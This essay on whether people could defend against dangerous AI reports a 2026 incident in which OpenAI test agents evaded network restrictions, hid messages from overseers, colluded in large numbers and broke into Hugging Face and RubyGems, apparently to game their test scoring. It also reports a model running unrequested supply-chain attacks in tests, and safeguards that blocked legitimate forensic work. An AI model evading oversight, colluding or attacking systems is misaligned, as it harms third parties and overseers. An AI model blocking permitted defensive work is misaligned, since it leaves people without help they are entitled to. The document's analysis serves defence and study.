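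*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that this is not enough. It points out that people are spread across the world and can adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. Yudkowsky and Soares can't give a detailed answer, for good reason. As Nielsen notes, it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find a route to catastrophe that people can already describe in detail. But the lack of detail also makes their claim very hard to test.

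Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against the best chess program, which anyone can predict will win even though nobody can predict its moves. However, chess players start with equal pieces, and a strong player can beat the program if it starts with few enough. A newly escaped superintelligence might have little more than some stolen computing time, while people would have armies, factories and power stations. People's advantage would shrink if they had little time to think, or had already put AI in charge of the factories and power stations.

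### The assumptions that decide the dispute

Defenders need time to respond. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. People wouldn't think or hold meetings any faster, so they would have less than a tenth of the usual time to respond to each development.

Suppose a dangerous ability reaches freely available models a year after a frontier developer first notices it, and hospitals need nine months to repair the software it threatens. The hospitals finish with three months to spare. If the ability spreads twice as fast and they work no faster, they are exposed for three months. Nielsen (2025) raises the same concern in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks dealing with problems as they arise has worked well for most inventions, but it depends on institutions being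 able to keep up.

If many people have AI systems about as capable as the attacker's, they can use them for defence. In his 2025 response to the scenario *AI 2027*, Buterin objected that such stories give the attacker extraordinary new tools while everybody else's defences hardly improve. His objection is weaker if one system gets far ahead of the rest, or if the systems meant to defend people cooperate with the attacker.

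**The balance between attack and defence.** Suppose an attacker tries to break into 1,000 organisations, and each has an independent 99% chance of keeping it out. The attacker will get into about ten. If a single break-in is enough to cause a catastrophe, the defence will almost certainly fail. If the attacker has to disable half the organisations, it has almost no chance. But if all 1,000 depend on the same software, one flaw could let the attacker into all of them.

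Defensive research can create dangers of its own. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that an army scientist who worked on defences against biological weapons had sent them.

The chief executive of Google has called the underlying risk "pretty high", but argued that people become more likely to rally as it rises. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares criticise him for expecting others to solve a problem he is helping to create. His hope depends on warnings that frighten people without killing them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to give none. Weaker systems could still misbehave openly first, as happened in 2026.

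### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into part of Hugging Face's computer systems, although nobody had told them to. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the early events from a talk OpenAI gave in August. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes its response, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports what outsiders found later.

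| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed or acted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents get round network restrictions and leave one another messages | OpenAI engineers see some unauthorised traffic but miss its wider significance | *Who Can Say No?* |
| 13 May | Agents take over two Hugging Face user accounts and probe the site | An independent researcher, in September | The Straits Times |
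| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage inside OpenAI | OpenAI deletes the messages and repairs a flaw | Willison |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's internal systems | Hugging Face, with AI-assisted monitoring | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible | It has also told law enforcement | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | OpenAI, after an internal investigation | The Straits Times |

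Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents had carried it out. OpenAI learned of the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials, which Hugging Face had already cancelled because the attacker had used them. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attack without naming OpenAI.

Several groups then investigated. Security officers in the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August, and the UN's scientific panel published one in September. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

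Outsiders kept finding things that OpenAI had missed. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a researcher in Germany, found the probing in May. He thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if the company had noticed it. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI staff realised their agents had also attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after the Nightingale Collective found the evidence.

After the attack, which had spread over a weekend, Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. Anthropic also searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three break-ins by its models, then a fourth. It probably wouldn't have looked so soon without the news from OpenAI.

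### What the defence shows

Hugging Face's response suggests that outside defence can limit some of the harm. It detected and removed an unfamiliar kind of attacker, and found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets. Ordinary precautions would have helped even more. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating untrusted code and limiting what each account can access, and concludes that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

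AI also helped the defenders keep up. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model often lacks the context to judge a request, and Buterin's preference for tools that defenders control themselves, although attackers can download the same model.

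The attack gives less reason to think that warning signs will prevent harm or that AI systems can be kept from cooperating with each other. OpenAI had two months of warning signs before the attack. When it wiped the agents' message board, they built another within days of the tests restarting. If hundreds of agents can work together despite attempts to separate them, a defence that relies on some AI systems policing others needs better evidence that they won't collude.

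None of this shows that people could stop a superintelligence. These agents left thousands of records behind, and METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. A system trying to destroy Hugging Face could have done much more damage in the same weekend, and a much more capable one might have falsified the records. Hugging Face could also rebuild its computers, whereas deaths in a pandemic would be permanent.

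The known attacks are also a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody noticed. Outside researchers revealed the RubyGems case, and nobody can count the attacks that remain undetected. People's success against the attacks they detect is therefore weak evidence of how they would fare against a system that was very good at hiding.

### The maintainer who said no

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes go into software that anyone can use and inspect, so one careful maintainer can protect everyone who installs the program.

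But the Institute's other results show how much would depend on that person. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack through software its targets relied on, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one completed attack in ten Astra runs is about 97% (1 − 0.708^10). Real targets may be harder or easier to attack than simulated ones.

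Human attackers have already got past this kind of check. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door in xz, a widely used piece of software. One of its maintainers had inserted the back door after spending more than two years earning the project's trust. Freund's discovery shows the value of letting outsiders inspect software, but it depended on the attacker making a mistake that somebody happened to notice, and a superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes.

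### Losing control through ordinary decisions

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that happens without an attack. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies and rulers have less reason to care what people want once they can replace those people with AI.

A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can more safely ignore its citizens, as some governments with oil wealth do. The companies can use their profits to influence the law, and weaker laws let them replace more people with AI. AI-made news and entertainment could make these changes seem normal, and none of this requires an AI system to deceive anyone or seize power.

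In this scenario, many separate choices cause the catastrophe. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can gain $5 million by handing its management to AI. Each handover also does $20 million of damage, shared equally by all 1,000 companies, because it makes it harder for people to change course. A company bears only $20,000 of the damage it causes, so it goes ahead. If they all do, each gains $5 million and loses $20 million.

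A company that refuses on its own gives up $5 million and barely reduces the damage, but a rule that bound all 1,000 companies would leave each $15 million better off. Distributed actors can therefore help, mainly by setting common rules. A union could negotiate a rule for an industry, a profession could require its members to make certain decisions themselves, and voters could demand a law while governments still need them.

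Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have good commercial reasons to keep control of their AI systems. This is a fair reply to the worry that managers will be careless, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, because a company could control its systems perfectly while the public lost all influence over the company.

Delegating work to AI is not always dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts the loss of influence as permanent only when people have no realistic way to get it back. A hospital that lets AI plan its operations can take the planning back as long as some of its staff still know how to do it, but this may be impossible ten years after the last of them has retired.

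*Who Can Say No?* suggests ways to keep such decisions reversible. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and managers are not allowed to punish them. An organisation that uses AI could give its staff the same protection and publish how many decisions changed after somebody objected. That number would be better evidence of human oversight than a policy that promises it, although it would mean little if the remaining staff no longer understood the decisions well enough to object.

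Defending against AI attacks may push people to hand control to AI. Hugging Face needed AI to keep up with the agents, but it could still send an alert to a person and wait a few minutes for an answer. If attacks become much faster, a hospital may have to let its defensive system disconnect computers, including those doctors are using to treat patients, without asking anyone.
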